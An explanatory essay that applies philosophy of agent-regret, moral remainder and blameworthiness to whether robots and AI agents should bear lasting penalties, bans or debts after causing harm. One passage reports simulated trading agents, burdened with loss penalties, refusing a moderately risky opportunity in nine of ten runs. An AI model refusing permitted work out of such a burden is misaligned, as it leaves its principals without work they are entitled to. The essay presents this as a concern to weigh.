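# Should artificial agents carry lasting costs for past harms they caused?

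## What does it mean for an artificial agent to carry a cost for past harm?

An artificial agent is a system that chooses its own actions, such as a robot, a self-driving car or a language model that operates other software. When an agent hurts someone, its operators usually try to fix what went wrong by retraining it, correcting its map or replacing a sensor. Some designers also impose a lasting cost, which is a burden that stays on the agent after the fix and goes beyond anything it learned about the world from the harm. For example, the agent may earn less reward from then on, lose access to places or tools, or owe work to the person it hurt.

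Suppose a warehouse robot can carry boxes the long way round or through a narrow aisle where people pick stock by hand. One morning it takes the shortcut, rounds a corner and breaks a worker's foot.

### How the robot decides

Most research on the subject uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the standard definitions. The agent acts in an environment, here the warehouse. At each step it has a state, which is the information its next reward and next situation depend on. For the robot, this includes its position, its load and whether anyone is standing in the aisle. The agent picks an action, such as turning left, and receives a reward, a single number. The robot might gain points for each delivery, lose a few for each minute and lose many for an injury. The agent's policy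 is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights.

The agent aims for a high return, which is the sum of its future rewards. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. In Murphy's example, γ is 0.99, and a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 now. Discounting matters a good deal for lasting costs because they extend into the future. A penalty of 1 on every step forever adds up to 100 when γ is 0.99, but only 10 when γ is 0.9.

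In the simplest version of this set-up, reward depends only on the present state and action, so past harm doesn't affect it unless the designer includes that harm in the state. This is always possible, because a state can hold as much of the past as the designer likes.

### Learning from a harm and paying for it

Suppose the shortcut saves enough time to earn the robot 3 units of reward per trip, and the penalty for an injury is 200. The robot has made 98 trips through the aisle without hurting anyone. A common way to estimate a risk from such a short record is to add one imaginary good outcome and one imaginary bad one, which puts the chance of injury at 1 in 100. The expected loss is 2, less than the 3 gained, so the robot takes the aisle. On trip 99 it hits the worker. The same formula now gives 2 in 101, which raises the expected loss to almost 4, so the robot switches to the long way.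 Only its estimate of the risk has changed, since the penalty for an injury is still 200.

Training can also change the policy. Murphy distinguishes an agent's beliefs about its surroundings from the parameters of its policy, which a learning algorithm updates more slowly. If engineers retrain the robot overnight on the log of the accident, it may brake before every blind corner the next day, even in buildings it has never entered. The one-off penalty of 200 is the signal for this retraining, so it is part of how the robot learns rather than a lasting cost.

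Suppose a robot has harmed someone in a warehouse accident and has learned everything it can from it. One way to check whether the robot also carries a lasting cost is to compare it with a second robot that has the same beliefs and weights but got them from a simulator, without anyone being harmed. The lasting cost is any difference that leaves the first robot worse off the next morning, whether it earns less, has fewer routes open to it or owes somebody something. If both robots face the same rewards, routes and duties, the first carries no lasting cost.

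The distinction matters most when the agent learns almost nothing from the harm. Suppose the operators already knew from millions of trips that the risk was 1 in 100. One more injury barely changes the estimate. The shortcut still beats the long way by 1 unit per trip, so an agent that only learns will drive back into the aisle the next morning. That is the correct choice by the numbers its designers gave it, but many people would feel that something was missing.

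Mopgar (2026), in *Emotional Cost Functions for AI Safety*, makes a similar distinction for agents built on language models, between "processing" a harm, in which the agent draws a conclusion and turns the experience into a policy, and "living with" it, in which the harm stays present and unresolved. Mopgar tells the two apart by wording, counting past tense and extracted lessons as processing, and present tense and open questions as living with the harm. This test seems too weak to establish a cost, because a story in the present tense burdens an agent only if it changes what the agent gets, may do or must do.

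The word "regret" is confusing here because its meaning in machine learning has nothing to do with emotion. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) defines it as the shortfall in expected return relative to an optimal policy. In the earlier example of the aisle with a known risk of 1 in 100, a robot that takes the long way 100 times and hurts nobody has a regret of 100. A robot that takes the shortcut every time and breaks a foot has a regret of zero, because it followed the best policy available. The ordinary meaning of regret is nearly the opposite, and so is what philosophers call agent-regret, which only the person who caused a harm can feel, even if they were not at fault.

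### Five forms of lasting cost

The simplest form is a lasting penalty: after an agent causes harm, it receives a little less reward on every later step, whatever it does. The penalty can be permanent, or it can follow a harm trace, a stored quantity that rises when harm occurs and then fades or persists. *Regret-Aware Policy Optimization* (Hiremath, 2026) trains agents on an objective that subtracts an amount proportional to the harm trace at each step. Despite the title, the method tracks stored harm, not regret in the technical sense. In the experiments, the trace loses a tenth of its value per step, so half of it is gone in about seven steps. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, a penalty that starts at 1 and fades at that rate lowers total discounted reward by about 9, compared with 100 for one that never fades.

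A designer can instead increase the penalty for the next harm. The robot receives no extra penalty while it hurts nobody, but the penalty rises from 200 for the first injury to 400 for the second. *The Past Is Not Past* (2026) applies this idea to errors rather than harms: during training, a penalty grows with the number of times the model has repeated a mistake. The paper proves that this extra penalty does not lower the expected score on the task, but the proof relies on the penalised outputs being errors. The robot's shortcut is a good choice on most trips, so its designers could not rely on that guarantee.

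The robot could also keep the same rewards but lose permissions. For example, the software that supervises the warehouse might no longer let it into any aisle with people in it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles did something similar in November 2026 when it barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and that the department cited "recurring incursions" into such zones. Waymo said the Highway 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), the restriction stays until the company corrects the problems. This makes the case borderline, because the ban addresses a present danger while the fault persists. Only a restriction that continued after the repair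 would clearly be a cost for the past incursions.

Permissions can also depend on a running record. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, software for controlling AI agents, gives each agent a trust score out of 1,000. In one example, another agent must score at least 700 to pass a check. The score drops over time unless positive signals arrive. If an accident lowered the robot's score to 650 under a scheme like this, waiting would lower it further.

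A debt is different because the agent can work it off. Say the robot owes forty hours of fetching and carrying to the injured worker's team, which is now a person short. Each hour it works reduces the balance, and the obligation ends when the balance reaches zero. The passage of time alone doesn't reduce it. Someone has to set the amount and check the work, and some harms can't be properly repaired, since forty hours of carrying won't heal the worker's foot.

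The last form changes the robot's surroundings rather than the robot, so that the place where the harm happened becomes harder to reach. Hiremath names access control for warehouse zones as one use. The system divides the environment into regions and keeps two numbers for each: a harm trace that fades, and a "scar" that grows only while the trace is above a threshold. Every possible destination gets a weight, exp(−w_G·G − w_H·H), where G is the trace, H is the scar, and w_G and w_H set how strongly each counts. The system multiplies the usual probability of reaching each destination by its weight and rescales the results to sum to one.

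Suppose the controller used to send the robot through the aisle half the time. Suppose also that the trace has faded, the aisle has a scar of 1, and w_H is 2, as in Hiremath's experiments. The aisle's weight is then about 0.14, compared with 1 for the unscarred long way, and the robot's chance of ending up in the aisle falls from 50% to 12%. The robot can still choose the shortcut as before, but the controller will usually route it elsewhere. The weights have a minimum, so the system never closes a region completely.

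### Where the cost is kept and how long it lasts

| Lasting cost | Where designers can keep it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Standing charge | Reward function, with the harm trace in agent memory or on the platform | Fading, or nothing |
| Higher price for the next harm | Reward function, with a count of past harms in agent memory or on the platform | A reset of the count |
| Lost permissions | Surrounding platform | A fixed date, a correction, or nothing |
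| Debt | Agent memory or a ledger on the platform | Completed repair |
| Altered environment | Surrounding platform | Fading of the scar, or an operator's decision |

Where the penalty is placed matters, because a penalty in the reward function affects behaviour only while a training process or the agent's own planning uses the reward. If engineers freeze the robot's policy before shipping it, lowering its reward afterwards won't change how it drives.

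Training an agent under a standing or rising penalty changes its weights. A cost stored in the weights survives restarts and passes into every copy of the network. It is also the hardest kind to inspect or undo, because no one can identify the weights that encode the cost and separate them from those that encode the lesson.

Agent memory is easier to read and to erase. The software behind Mopgar's agents inserts a first-person story of the losses they have caused into every prompt, so the burden lasts as long as the text does. Memory can also affect reward. The simulated agents in *Evolving Afferent Architectures* (2026), which learn to avoid damage to themselves, receive separate penalties for predicted harm, for new damage, and for actions that resemble those that led to damage in similar contexts. An agent can therefore be penalized for repeating such an action even when no damage follows.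 If the predicted harm already reflects the earlier damage, the agent is penalized for it twice, and the second penalty is in effect a lasting cost.

A record on the surrounding platform can outlast the agent. For example, an aisle remains scarred even after the robot is replaced. Scars are permanent in Hiremath's basic version. A variant multiplies the scar by a number between 0.95 and 0.999 at each step, so its half-life ranges from about 14 steps to about 700. Hiremath compares this decay to time-limited restrictions with periodic review.

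### Caution, too much caution, and luck

A lasting cost is meant to keep the agent from repeating the harm even if the lesson it learned wears off. In the warehouse example, 33 further safe trips by other robots would bring the estimated risk back under 1.5%, low enough to make the shortcut worthwhile, and the robot would return to the aisle. Hiremath has a similar worry about recommendation systems, where a penalty suppresses harmful content for a while, then decays, and the same content spreads again.

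Whether holding the agent back is good depends on why its caution faded. If its risk estimate is accurate and 200 is the right penalty for a broken foot, the extra caution only wastes time. The case for a lasting cost looks strongest where the agent learns badly, where its designers have set the penalty too low, or where it owes something that no forecast of future accidents can capture.

The opposing fear is that an agent will be too burdened to do its job. In a simulated trading task, Mopgar gave some agents a history of losses as numerical penalties, and they refused a moderately risky opportunity in nine runs out of ten. Agents given the same losses as a plain written account took a reduced position every time, so the form of the record seems to matter as well as the size of the losses. Anthropic addresses the same tension in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character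 it wants its Claude models to have. The company hopes that Claude will own its mistakes and learn from them without "excessive anxiety, self-flagellation, perfectionism, or scrupulosity", the last being persistent worry about one's own wrongdoing out of proportion to the evidence. One of its reasons is that fear distorts judgment.

Luck is a separate problem. If 100 identical robots each take the shortcut 20 times, with a 1% chance of injuring someone on each trip, about 18 of them will have hurt somebody, though none drove worse than the others. If the cost is permanent and falls on each robot separately, those 18 will go on working under charges, bans or debts that the other 82 have so far escaped. The gap may widen if the burdened robots stop using the aisle and so never build up a safe record there. Errors in the record make this worse. Hiremath warns that a persistent scar can entrench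 a mistake when the harm signal is noisy or the system blames the wrong region.

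## Does a blameless or justified harm leave something owed?

A robot that takes the aisle at a known risk of 1 in 100 makes the right choice by its designers' numbers. If it breaks a worker's foot, it has almost nothing to learn from the accident. Philosophers have argued for about sixty years over whether a person in that position still owes anything. Much of the argument goes back to two essays by the English philosopher Bernard Williams. "Ethical Consistency" (1965) is about people who knowingly leave one moral claim unmet in order to meet another. "Moral Luck" (1976) includes a case of someone who kills by accident and without fault.

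### The obligation that loses

Williams begins *Ethical Consistency* by complaining that philosophers had come to treat emotions as uninteresting accompaniments to moral judgment. He thought that people's feelings have a lot to do with whether they are admirable.

One of the essay's examples is Agamemnon, who commands the Greek expedition against Troy. A seer tells him that a goddess is holding up the fleet and that he must sacrifice his daughter to satisfy her. As a commander he ought to further the expedition, and as a father he ought not to kill his child. Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, stresses that for Williams this conflict arises from the facts rather than from logic. In a world without the goddess, Agamemnon could fulfil both duties.

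When someone faces two conflicting obligations and chooses correctly, a common view holds that the other obligation only seemed to apply. Williams thinks this view treats obligations as if they were beliefs. Someone who believes both that a shop closes at five and that it closes at six has to drop one belief, because they can't both be true. But someone who wants to go to a friend's wedding and to sit with a dying aunt on the same day can choose the aunt and still wish they had been at the wedding. Williams argues that obligations behave more like desires, and that theories modeling them on beliefs "eliminate from the scene the ought that is not acted upon" (quoted in Johnson's master's thesis on the debate). Philosophers use the term "moral remainder" for what someone still owes or regrets after acting rightly at the expense of a real moral claim.

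Keeping both obligations alive seems to produce a contradiction:

1. Agamemnon ought to do *a*.
2. He ought to do *b*.
3. He cannot do both.
4. From 1 and 2, he ought to do *a* and *b* together.
5. From 3, it is not the case that he ought to do *a* and *b* together, because "ought" implies "can".

Williams avoids the contradiction by rejecting the step to line 4, which logicians call agglomeration. He argues that nobody in Agamemnon's position thinks he ought to do both things; "what he thinks is that he ought to do each of them". Beirlaen agrees about Agamemnon but shows that ordinary reasoning needs agglomeration elsewhere. Suppose the law obliges Smith either to fight in the army or to do some other service, and that Smith, a pacifist, ought not to fight. People would naturally conclude that Smith ought to do the other service, and in standard logics of obligation that conclusion depends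 on combining the two premises. Beirlaen therefore lets obligations combine only when the agent can meet them together, which preserves the conclusion about Smith and avoids the contradiction in Agamemnon's case.

This makes it possible for the losing obligation to survive, but Williams also has to show that it does, and part of his argument is about time. Once Agamemnon has done *a*, he can no longer do *b*, so nobody can now require it of him. Before that, he could have done *b*, and choosing *a* doesn't make it false that he ought to have done so. As Johnson explains, Williams is separating the "ought" of moral principle, as in "I ought not to lie", from the "ought" in "what ought I to do?". Deliberation has to pick one action, but a moral principle can still apply to the action not chosen.

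Johnson doubts that any of this will persuade people who don't already believe in remainders. Fives (2024) objects that even if the losing obligation was a genuine reason, Williams still needs to explain why anyone should regret not acting on it. The objection seems right, since people often pass up good reasons without regret. For example, a traveller who had good reason to take the early train but better reason to take the late one doesn't regret taking the late one.

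Unlike the traveller, Agamemnon acted against a reason that was somebody's claim on him. A doctor who rightly leaves one patient to save several others has also refused someone who can ask why. Sussman (2014), in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, suggests that the doctor may owe that patient an explanation, a willingness to hear out his anger, and perhaps extra effort on his behalf later. This seems a better basis for remainder than the comparison with desire, because it identifies who still has a claim and what would meet it.

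### The lorry driver

The driver in "Moral Luck" is sober and attentive, keeps to a safe speed and has looked after his lorry. A child runs out in front of him and he kills her. Williams thinks we would expect this man to feel something that a witness wouldn't, and calls it agent-regret. Sussman sets out how it differs from the feelings on either side of it:

| Feeling | Who can have it | Does it assume fault? | Does it involve making amends? |
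|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | Anyone who hears of the accident | No | No |
| Agent-regret | Only the person who did it | No | Yes |
| Remorse | Only the person who did it | Yes | Yes |

Unlike a witness, who regrets that the child died, the driver regrets that he killed her, and he feels he must do something for her parents himself. If he only wanted to spare the parents from bearing the whole loss, an insurance fund could pay them and would spread the cost more fairly. Williams insists that no payment from a common fund could replace the driver's own efforts. Other people would tell the driver that he has nothing to apologise for, but they would think badly of him if he had already reached that conclusion himself.

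Williams thought it would be "a kind of insanity" never to have such feelings. Actions always have effects that nobody planned, so a person who felt responsible only for what they intended would cut themselves off from most of what they do. Williams doubted that anyone could do this and keep their identity as an agent.

Agent-regret matters for lasting costs because it is distinct from learning a lesson. The driver may decide to check his brakes more often than anyone could ask, but Sussman points out that his apology need not include any resolution to drive differently, since he drove well. A robot that only updated its estimate of the risk would lack whatever agent-regret adds.

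Thomas Nagel, an American philosopher, replied to Williams in a paper of the same name. *Responsibility and Moral Luck*, a textbook chapter that reproduces Nagel's text, starts from the thought that we can't morally assess people for what is beyond their control. On that principle, the faultless driver has no cause to reproach himself, however terrible he feels. Nagel also considered a driver who had put off having his brakes checked. The driver may never think about this small fault again if no child runs out, but if one does and the brakes fail, he will blame himself for a death, although he was equally negligent either way. Nagel called this moral luck and thought we had no satisfactory solution to it. The 18 robots in every 100 that hurt somebody in the aisle also differ from the other 82 by luck, so a charge based on outcomes would make their rewards depend on moral luck.

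### Marcus on preventing the next conflict

Ruth Barcan Marcus, an American logician, drew a practical conclusion from remainder in "Moral Dilemmas and Consistency" (1980). Critics had taken conflicts between duties as a sign that a moral code was inconsistent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, Marcus answered that a set of rules is consistent if there is some possible world in which people could obey all of them in all circumstances. A defence lawyer, for example, has to keep a client's secrets and be candid with the court. These duties conflict when the client commits perjury, but they wouldn't in a world where clients told the truth.

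Marcus argues that if conflicts are real and leave a remainder however people settle them, people have a reason to arrange their lives and institutions so that fewer conflicts arise. *The denial of moral dilemmas as a regulative ideal* (Cholbi, 2016) gives the example of a physician who has faced too many painful choices about dying patients and starts to campaign for better palliative care. Marcus's argument is the closest of the philosophical arguments about remainder to a case for useful caution.

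Comparing the penalties for each option shows where such caution could come from. Suppose two workers collapse at opposite ends of the warehouse and the robot can get a first-aid kit to only one of them in time. Sayre-McCord's *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) defines a genuine dilemma as a situation in which one does something morally wrong whatever one does. If this is such a case, the robot would incur a penalty for wrongdoing whichever worker it helped, so the penalty couldn't affect its choice between them.

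A remainder charge could affect decisions made before the emergency. Suppose the designers count a worker left without help as a loss of 200, a double emergency happens one day in 100, and a second kit at the far end of the building costs 3 a day. The kit prevents an expected loss of 2 a day, so it isn't worth having. If the designers add a remainder charge of 150, the kit prevents an expected loss of 3.5 a day and is worth having.

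This works only if whoever bears the charge can move the kit. Marcus was writing about people with some control over their lives and institutions. If the warehouse manager decides where the kits go, a charge on the robot changes nothing.

The example also doesn't show that the extra caution is right. If 200 was the correct figure, the second kit wastes 1 a day. A follower of Marcus would have to say that failing someone with a claim on you is worse than the loss they suffer, and that the figure of 200 left this out. That may be true, but it is a reason to set the right figure in advance, and a manager who accepted it could install the second kit before anyone had collapsed. The past harm only reminds the manager of a reason that already applied.

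The advice also doesn't depend on feeling bad. Greenspan (1983) discusses Marcus's case of a doctor who can save only one of two patients in equal need, and doubts that the doctor should feel guilty. A doctor who felt no guilt could still see that the ward needed another doctor.

### Is there only a loss?

Defenders of moral remainder often argue from feelings. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied France who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother, who had only him to console her. The argument goes that he would rightly feel remorse whichever he chose. Remorse is right only if one has done wrong, so he would have done wrong either way.

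Earl Conee and Terrance McConnell replied that this argument assumes what it sets out to prove, and Philippa Foot also denied that such feelings show a broken obligation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the reply with the case of an army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic. She will intensely regret the pain she causes, but she will be right to think she did nothing wrong. Everyone agrees that the student should feel something bad, but calling it remorse already assumes that he did wrong. The strength of the feeling can't show whether it is regret or remorse, since both can be mild or severe.

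This reply defeats the argument from feelings, but it doesn't rule out a remainder, meaning something still owed after a justified act. W. D. Ross pointed out in 1930 that someone who rightly breaks a minor promise to help a person in need should still make it up to the person they let down. "Only a loss" describes this poorly, because a loss can happen without anyone having to answer for it.

Even so, not every duty to make things up to someone is a sign of remainder. In Simon Blackburn's example, a coach rightly picks Agnes for the team over Belinda, then talks to Belinda, encourages her and gives her some tips. The coach had no conflict of obligations, but Blackburn argues that compensation, or something like it, can still be appropriate. The encyclopedia calls this basic decency. So if a robot should help someone afterwards, a designer can't infer from this that the robot wronged them,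 or even that it faced a moral conflict.

### Is it unreasonable to regret what one did?

Spinoza held in the *Ethics* (1677) that repentance is not a virtue and that a person who repents is doubly wretched, for the act and for the sorrow. Rüdiger Bittner took up this idea in 1992, arguing that it isn't reasonable to regret what one did, since people can see that they acted badly, and do better, without suffering over it. The philosophy dissertation *How Should One Feel?* (2002) similarly argues that a truly admirable agent facing a moral dilemma would not have the painful emotions that most people think appropriate.

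Williams anticipated the objection that such regret is irrational. If "irrational" means that a fully admirable person would never feel it, he held that the claim is "just false". If it doesn't mean that, then an admirable person is sometimes irrational, and irrationality isn't always a fault. This reply rejects the objection more than it refutes it.

Others have defended self-reproach on the grounds that people who feel it are more likely to compensate those they hurt and to change the conditions that led to the harm. Cholbi objects that this shows only that self-reproach would be good, when the question was whether it is accurate. A false belief that one's brakes are bad might also make one a safer driver. Similarly, evidence that a lasting penalty improves an artificial agent's behaviour is not evidence that the agent deserves it.

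Cholbi's own account is meant to show that the reproach is accurate even if the person did nothing wrong. People deliberate on the assumption that every moral conflict has a solution, much as scientists assume that their theories will fit together. When they face a very hard conflict, they are reminded that their reasoning may fail to find one. This makes them rationally anxious, and they direct the anxiety at themselves because the ideal of solving every conflict is their own. That would explain why Sophie, in William Styron's novel, might reproach herself after a Nazi camp guard makes her choose which of her two children will die, though nobody else would blame her. It would also mean that this part of the remainder creates no debt to anyone.

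Spinoza conceded that repentance does more good than harm because people seldom live by reason, and this suits the present question better than any of these replies. Repentance might be useful to an agent that learns badly, though not to one that reliably draws the right lesson from every accident. Poor learning was also the strongest practical argument for a lasting cost in the warehouse case.

### Does the driver confuse causing with fault?

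The lorry driver wasn't to blame for the death he caused, but his guilt may be more than a confusion he should get over in time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar driver, Bill, whose car kills a seven-year-old boy who has sledged under it. Bill was within the speed limit, had the right of way and couldn't have seen the boy coming. He feels something like guilt, though he doesn't deserve to, and a friend might advise him to see a therapist. Yet it would be chilling if Bill announced at once that he regretted the death but owed the parents no apology.

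Sussman shows that someone who thinks agent-regret is a mistake can still explain why its absence would be chilling. People judge their own conduct too kindly, so a decent driver who has hit a child will take seriously the possibility that he was at fault until someone less biased has cleared him. It is also better for him to risk an unneeded apology, which is usually a kindness, than to withhold one he owes, which is an injustice. The child's parents may well blame him at first, and it would be cruel to argue with them.

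The point about bias applies only partly to a robot. If investigators can establish from its logs that it braked in time, the robot doesn't need to keep suspecting that it was at fault, so a penalty justified by uncertainty about fault should end when the inquiry ends.

Susan Wolf offered a different defence of the driver, arguing that agent-regret expresses a "nameless virtue", a readiness to accept that our actions affect other people in ways we neither intend nor foresee. It involves no self-blame. Sussman argues that this account leaves out too much. If the driver only wishes fervently that he hadn't been the one driving, his wife can wish the same about him, and neither wish would move anyone to make amends. Sussman notes that other discussions also tend to leave out amends, including Marcia Baron's "Remorse and Agent-Regret" (1988).

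Sussman instead says that the accident briefly made the driver and the family enemies, though nobody was at fault. As the lorry approached the child, anyone who could have stopped it by ramming it would have been entitled to do so, even if that injured the innocent driver. The child, if armed, would have been entitled to fire at it. Once the danger is over, ordinary relations are possible again, but people need some way to acknowledge this together. They have no ceremony for it, so they borrow the one for wrongdoing. The driver asks for forgiveness, and the parents tell him there is nothing to forgive.

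Unlike insurance and the nameless virtue, this account explains why the amends have to be personal. It also explains why the driver shouldn't expect thanks if he saves a child by accident, since nobody became his enemy. It is less convincing about what the driver is sorry for. He is sorry that he killed a child, and that seems to have little to do with a right to stop the lorry that nobody had time to exercise.

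Wojtowicz, in *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect*, looks for ways to respond to the driver without blaming him, and finds possible models in tort law, which compensates people for injuries, and restorative justice, which brings together the people involved in a harm to repair it. That seems more promising than looking for a hidden fault in what he did. Agent-regret isn't a confusion as long as the driver thinks that, because he caused the harm, he must answer to the people affected, and not that he deserves to suffer.

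### What a penalty could represent

Philosophers have used "remainder" for at least three things that need not occur together: a fitting feeling, a duty to apologise or compensate, and a burden that the agent deserves to bear. Designers who want to give a robot a remainder usually work with a number, so it matters which of these a number could represent.

A reward penalty is a poor match for agent-regret. The driver's agent-regret is about a particular child and his own part in her death, and it would be misplaced if another lorry had in fact hit her. A deduction of 5 from a robot's reward isn't about anything, and it has the same effect on training whether the designer added it for a broken foot or a flat battery. The size of the deduction could perhaps track how strong a feeling should be, but strength doesn't even separate regret from remorse. A penalised robot may hesitate at the entrance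 to the aisle, as a person with bad memories of it would, but a badly calibrated distance sensor could produce the same behaviour.

A number can represent part of a duty, such as the robot's debt of forty hours to the injured worker's team. If the robot loses reward at every step in proportion to the hours still outstanding, it gains by working the debt off. Someone has to specify the rest of the duty separately, including that the hours count only if they go to that team and that the team can refuse them. A permanent deduction of 1 per step, unconnected to any repair, represents no duty, because the injured worker gets nothing from it. A deduction also can't substitute for giving an explanation or listening to a complaint.

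A past choice can leave an agent with a duty without calling for a penalty. Sussman imagines someone who repeatedly and rightly neglects Bob to help people in greater need. Each time, Bob's claim to be helped next grows stronger relative to theirs. Sussman suggests that this is a matter of fairness over time, not compensation for a wrong. A robot's designer could apply the same idea by raising the weight on Bob's next request by a fifth whenever the robot passes him over. The robot's past choices would then affect its later ones without burdening it.

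A deserved cost is the easiest of the three to write as a penalty, because it is a burden of a certain size, it needs no creditor, and the agent doesn't work it off. This assumes that a lower reward burdens a machine in a sense that matters, which is a separate and difficult question. But a blameless agent has no deserved cost to bear unless the feeling or the duty implies one, and neither does.

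Even if the driver ought to feel agent-regret, which is painful, it doesn't follow that he deserves to be hurt. A widow ought to grieve, and grief hurts too, but she doesn't deserve to suffer. The medic is right to feel terrible about the amputation, but nobody would think it fair to dock her pay for it. The way people treat the driver also suggests that he doesn't deserve to carry a cost. If he did, consoling him would help him escape justice, but his friends tell him that he couldn't have stopped in time, and everyone hopes that he will slowly come to believe it.

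An agent can fulfil the duty without losing anything, so the duty doesn't entail a deserved cost. Suppose the robot stands idle at night, and the injured worker's team has boxes to move on the night shift. If the robot works its forty hours then, the team receives everything it was owed and the robot is no worse off. If the robot had deserved a cost, it would still have to bear all of it. Williams's demand that the driver make amends in person doesn't change this, because it doesn't require the work to hurt him.

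Fault would make a difference. Sussman includes submitting to punishment among the things that remorse makes sense of, and describes guilt as a concern with what one deserves for a wrong. If a robot had driven through a stop signal to save time, and if machines can be responsible for such things, a deserved cost would at least be an intelligible response. The robot that took the aisle had estimated the risk fairly and ignored no signal. It may have forty hours of carrying to do, and its operators may owe the worker much more than that, but the lorry driver's case gives no reason to lower the robot's reward once the boxes are moved.

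## Should the burden ever end?

Suppose the warehouse robot was at fault after all. It drove through a stop signal to save time and broke a worker's foot, and everyone agrees that a machine can be responsible for that. Engineers then retrain it, it works off its forty hours, and the worker recovers and says he has no complaint left. It will always be true that the robot ran the signal. If that fact justified a deduction from the robot's reward the day after the accident, it seems to justify one on every later day too.

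The same problem comes up with people. A thief can apologise and pay the money back, but she can't change the fact that she stole. If the theft makes her guilt appropriate, it is hard to see how the guilt could ever stop being appropriate. Yet most people think that someone who stole a little money thirty years ago, and put it right, can stop feeling guilty.

### Reasons that never expire

Grief raises the same puzzle even when no one has done wrong. In *Do Reasons Expire?*, Marušić writes that his grief for his mother has almost entirely passed. Her death was his reason to grieve, and it hasn't changed, so he seems to be neglecting a reason he still has. He considers four solutions and finds them all inadequate. In *On the Appropriateness of Grief to its Object*, Ratcliffe, Richardson and Millar (2023) argue that such puzzles rest on a mistake about what people grieve for. On their account,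 people mainly grieve for possibilities lost from their own lives, and that loss takes time to work through.

The philosopher Agnes Callard accepts the uncomfortable conclusion that a good reason for anger never goes away, because no apology erases the original injury, as Cohen and Chasman explain in introducing a forum on the subject. Herman replies that a reason not to trust a past wrongdoer isn't a reason to give up on trust.

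A permanent reason can also sometimes be outweighed. *The Boundaries of Blameworthiness* (Fazeli, 2026), a doctoral thesis from Gothenburg, discusses Christopher Howard's view that regret can fit the facts forever and still be something a person should drop, for instance because it stops them looking after their children.

Others think resentment itself becomes less appropriate. Jules Coleman and Alexander Sarch hold that it can properly weaken over time, whatever the wrongdoer has done. Oded Na'aman holds that feeling some emotions makes them less appropriate, so having resented an injustice for a long time is part of what makes milder resentment appropriate now.

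A penalty could fade with calendar time or only as the robot bears it. Suppose a robot spends the year after an accident switched off in a storeroom. On the first schedule, most of the penalty will be gone when the robot returns to work. On the second, all of it will remain. The arguments for letting a penalty fade give little support to either schedule, because they are mostly about the people who respond to a wrong. A victim who has been angry for ten years may have good reason to let her anger go, but that has little bearing on what the wrongdoer deserves.

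### Once guilty, always guilty

The best-known defence of permanence is about blameworthiness, meaning that a person deserves blame or is a fitting target for it. Clarke, in *Is Blameworthiness Terminable?*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Someone who is guilty of a particular offence stays guilty of it forever.
2. Anyone who is guilty of an offence is to blame for it.
3. Anyone who is to blame for an offence is worthy of blame for it.
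4. So anyone who is once blameworthy for an offence is always blameworthy for it.

Clarke supports the first step by pointing out how odd it would be to say "I was guilty of that offence, but now I am innocent of it". Resentment may stop being fitting for a victim who has forgiven the offender, but Clarke thinks there could always be someone else whose blame would be fitting.

Khoury and Matheson, in *Is Blameworthiness Forever?*, think that people who find it obvious that blameworthiness is permanent confuse having been blameworthy with still being blameworthy. If a woman is a fast swimmer at twenty, it will always be true that she was fast at twenty, but she may not be fast at eighty. Similarly, it will always be true that a thief was blameworthy when she stole, but that doesn't settle whether she is blameworthy now.

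Fazeli makes a similar objection to Clarke, and it seems right. The first step is persuasive if "guilty" means only that someone did it and had no excuse. But then the second step needs an argument, because the two sides disagree about whether people who did it long ago are still to blame.

*Blameworthiness Is Terminable* (Matheson 2024) describes a woman who commits a minor theft, then apologises, compensates the victim, feels guilty and changes so thoroughly that stealing is no longer an option for her. The victim forgives her and trusts her again. Matheson argues that she is at least less blameworthy than before, and that even a tiny reduction would refute the view that blameworthiness is permanent. Clarke replies by imagining an acquaintance who knows all this but has never confronted her. The acquaintance still means to tell her what he thinks of the theft, and won't carry on as if nothing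 had happened until he has. Clarke doesn't find this attitude unfitting. Even if Clarke is right, very little blameworthiness remains, and it would support letting people look up the robot's accident and ask about it rather than lowering the robot's reward.

The permanent view also doesn't imply a permanent burden. Michael Zimmerman compares a person's moral history to a ledger that no one can erase. He holds that a man who has received all the punishment he deserved is still blameworthy, but deserves not to be punished any further. If the robot deserved to lose 100 units of reward in total and loses 1 a day, the deductions should stop after day 100, though the log entry can stay.

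### When the agent has changed

In Khoury and Matheson's own account, whether a wrongdoer is still blameworthy depends on what he is like now. They imagine Leon, who drinks from a well that lets people live for more than 500 years. At thirty he is a ruthless conquistador and massacres the native inhabitants of an island. By 530 he has the mind of a moral saint and no memory of the massacre. He is the same person by the usual tests, since his body and mind have continued without a break, but none of the beliefs, desires or intentions behind the massacre remain. Khoury and Matheson conclude that he is no longer blameworthy.

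In less extreme cases, they think blameworthiness falls as the relevant psychological connections weaken. It might hold steady for someone who never changes, decline slowly over decades, or drop suddenly after a moral epiphany. Good deeds count only as evidence of psychological change, so a little charity work doesn't reduce the blame for an atrocity.

A robot can change as much overnight as Leon does in five centuries. If engineers replace its whole network but leave the serial number on the chassis, a penalty attached to that number falls on a machine that shares only its body with the old one. When the change is only partial, the designers could test the old and new policies on 1,000 simulated stop signals. If the old policy drove through 300 and the new one drives through 3, about 1% of the fault is left, so a daily deduction of 5 would fall to 0.05.

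A cost that ends once the agent has fully learned its lesson gives little support to the idea of a lasting cost. Some people will think this lets the robot off too quickly. Andreas Brekke Carlsson argues that a wrongdoer who took a pill to remove a character flaw, so as to escape blame, would still be blameworthy because he would still deserve to feel guilty. Overnight retraining is much like that pill. But anyone who objects on these grounds must think the robot owes something besides improvement, and needs to say what.

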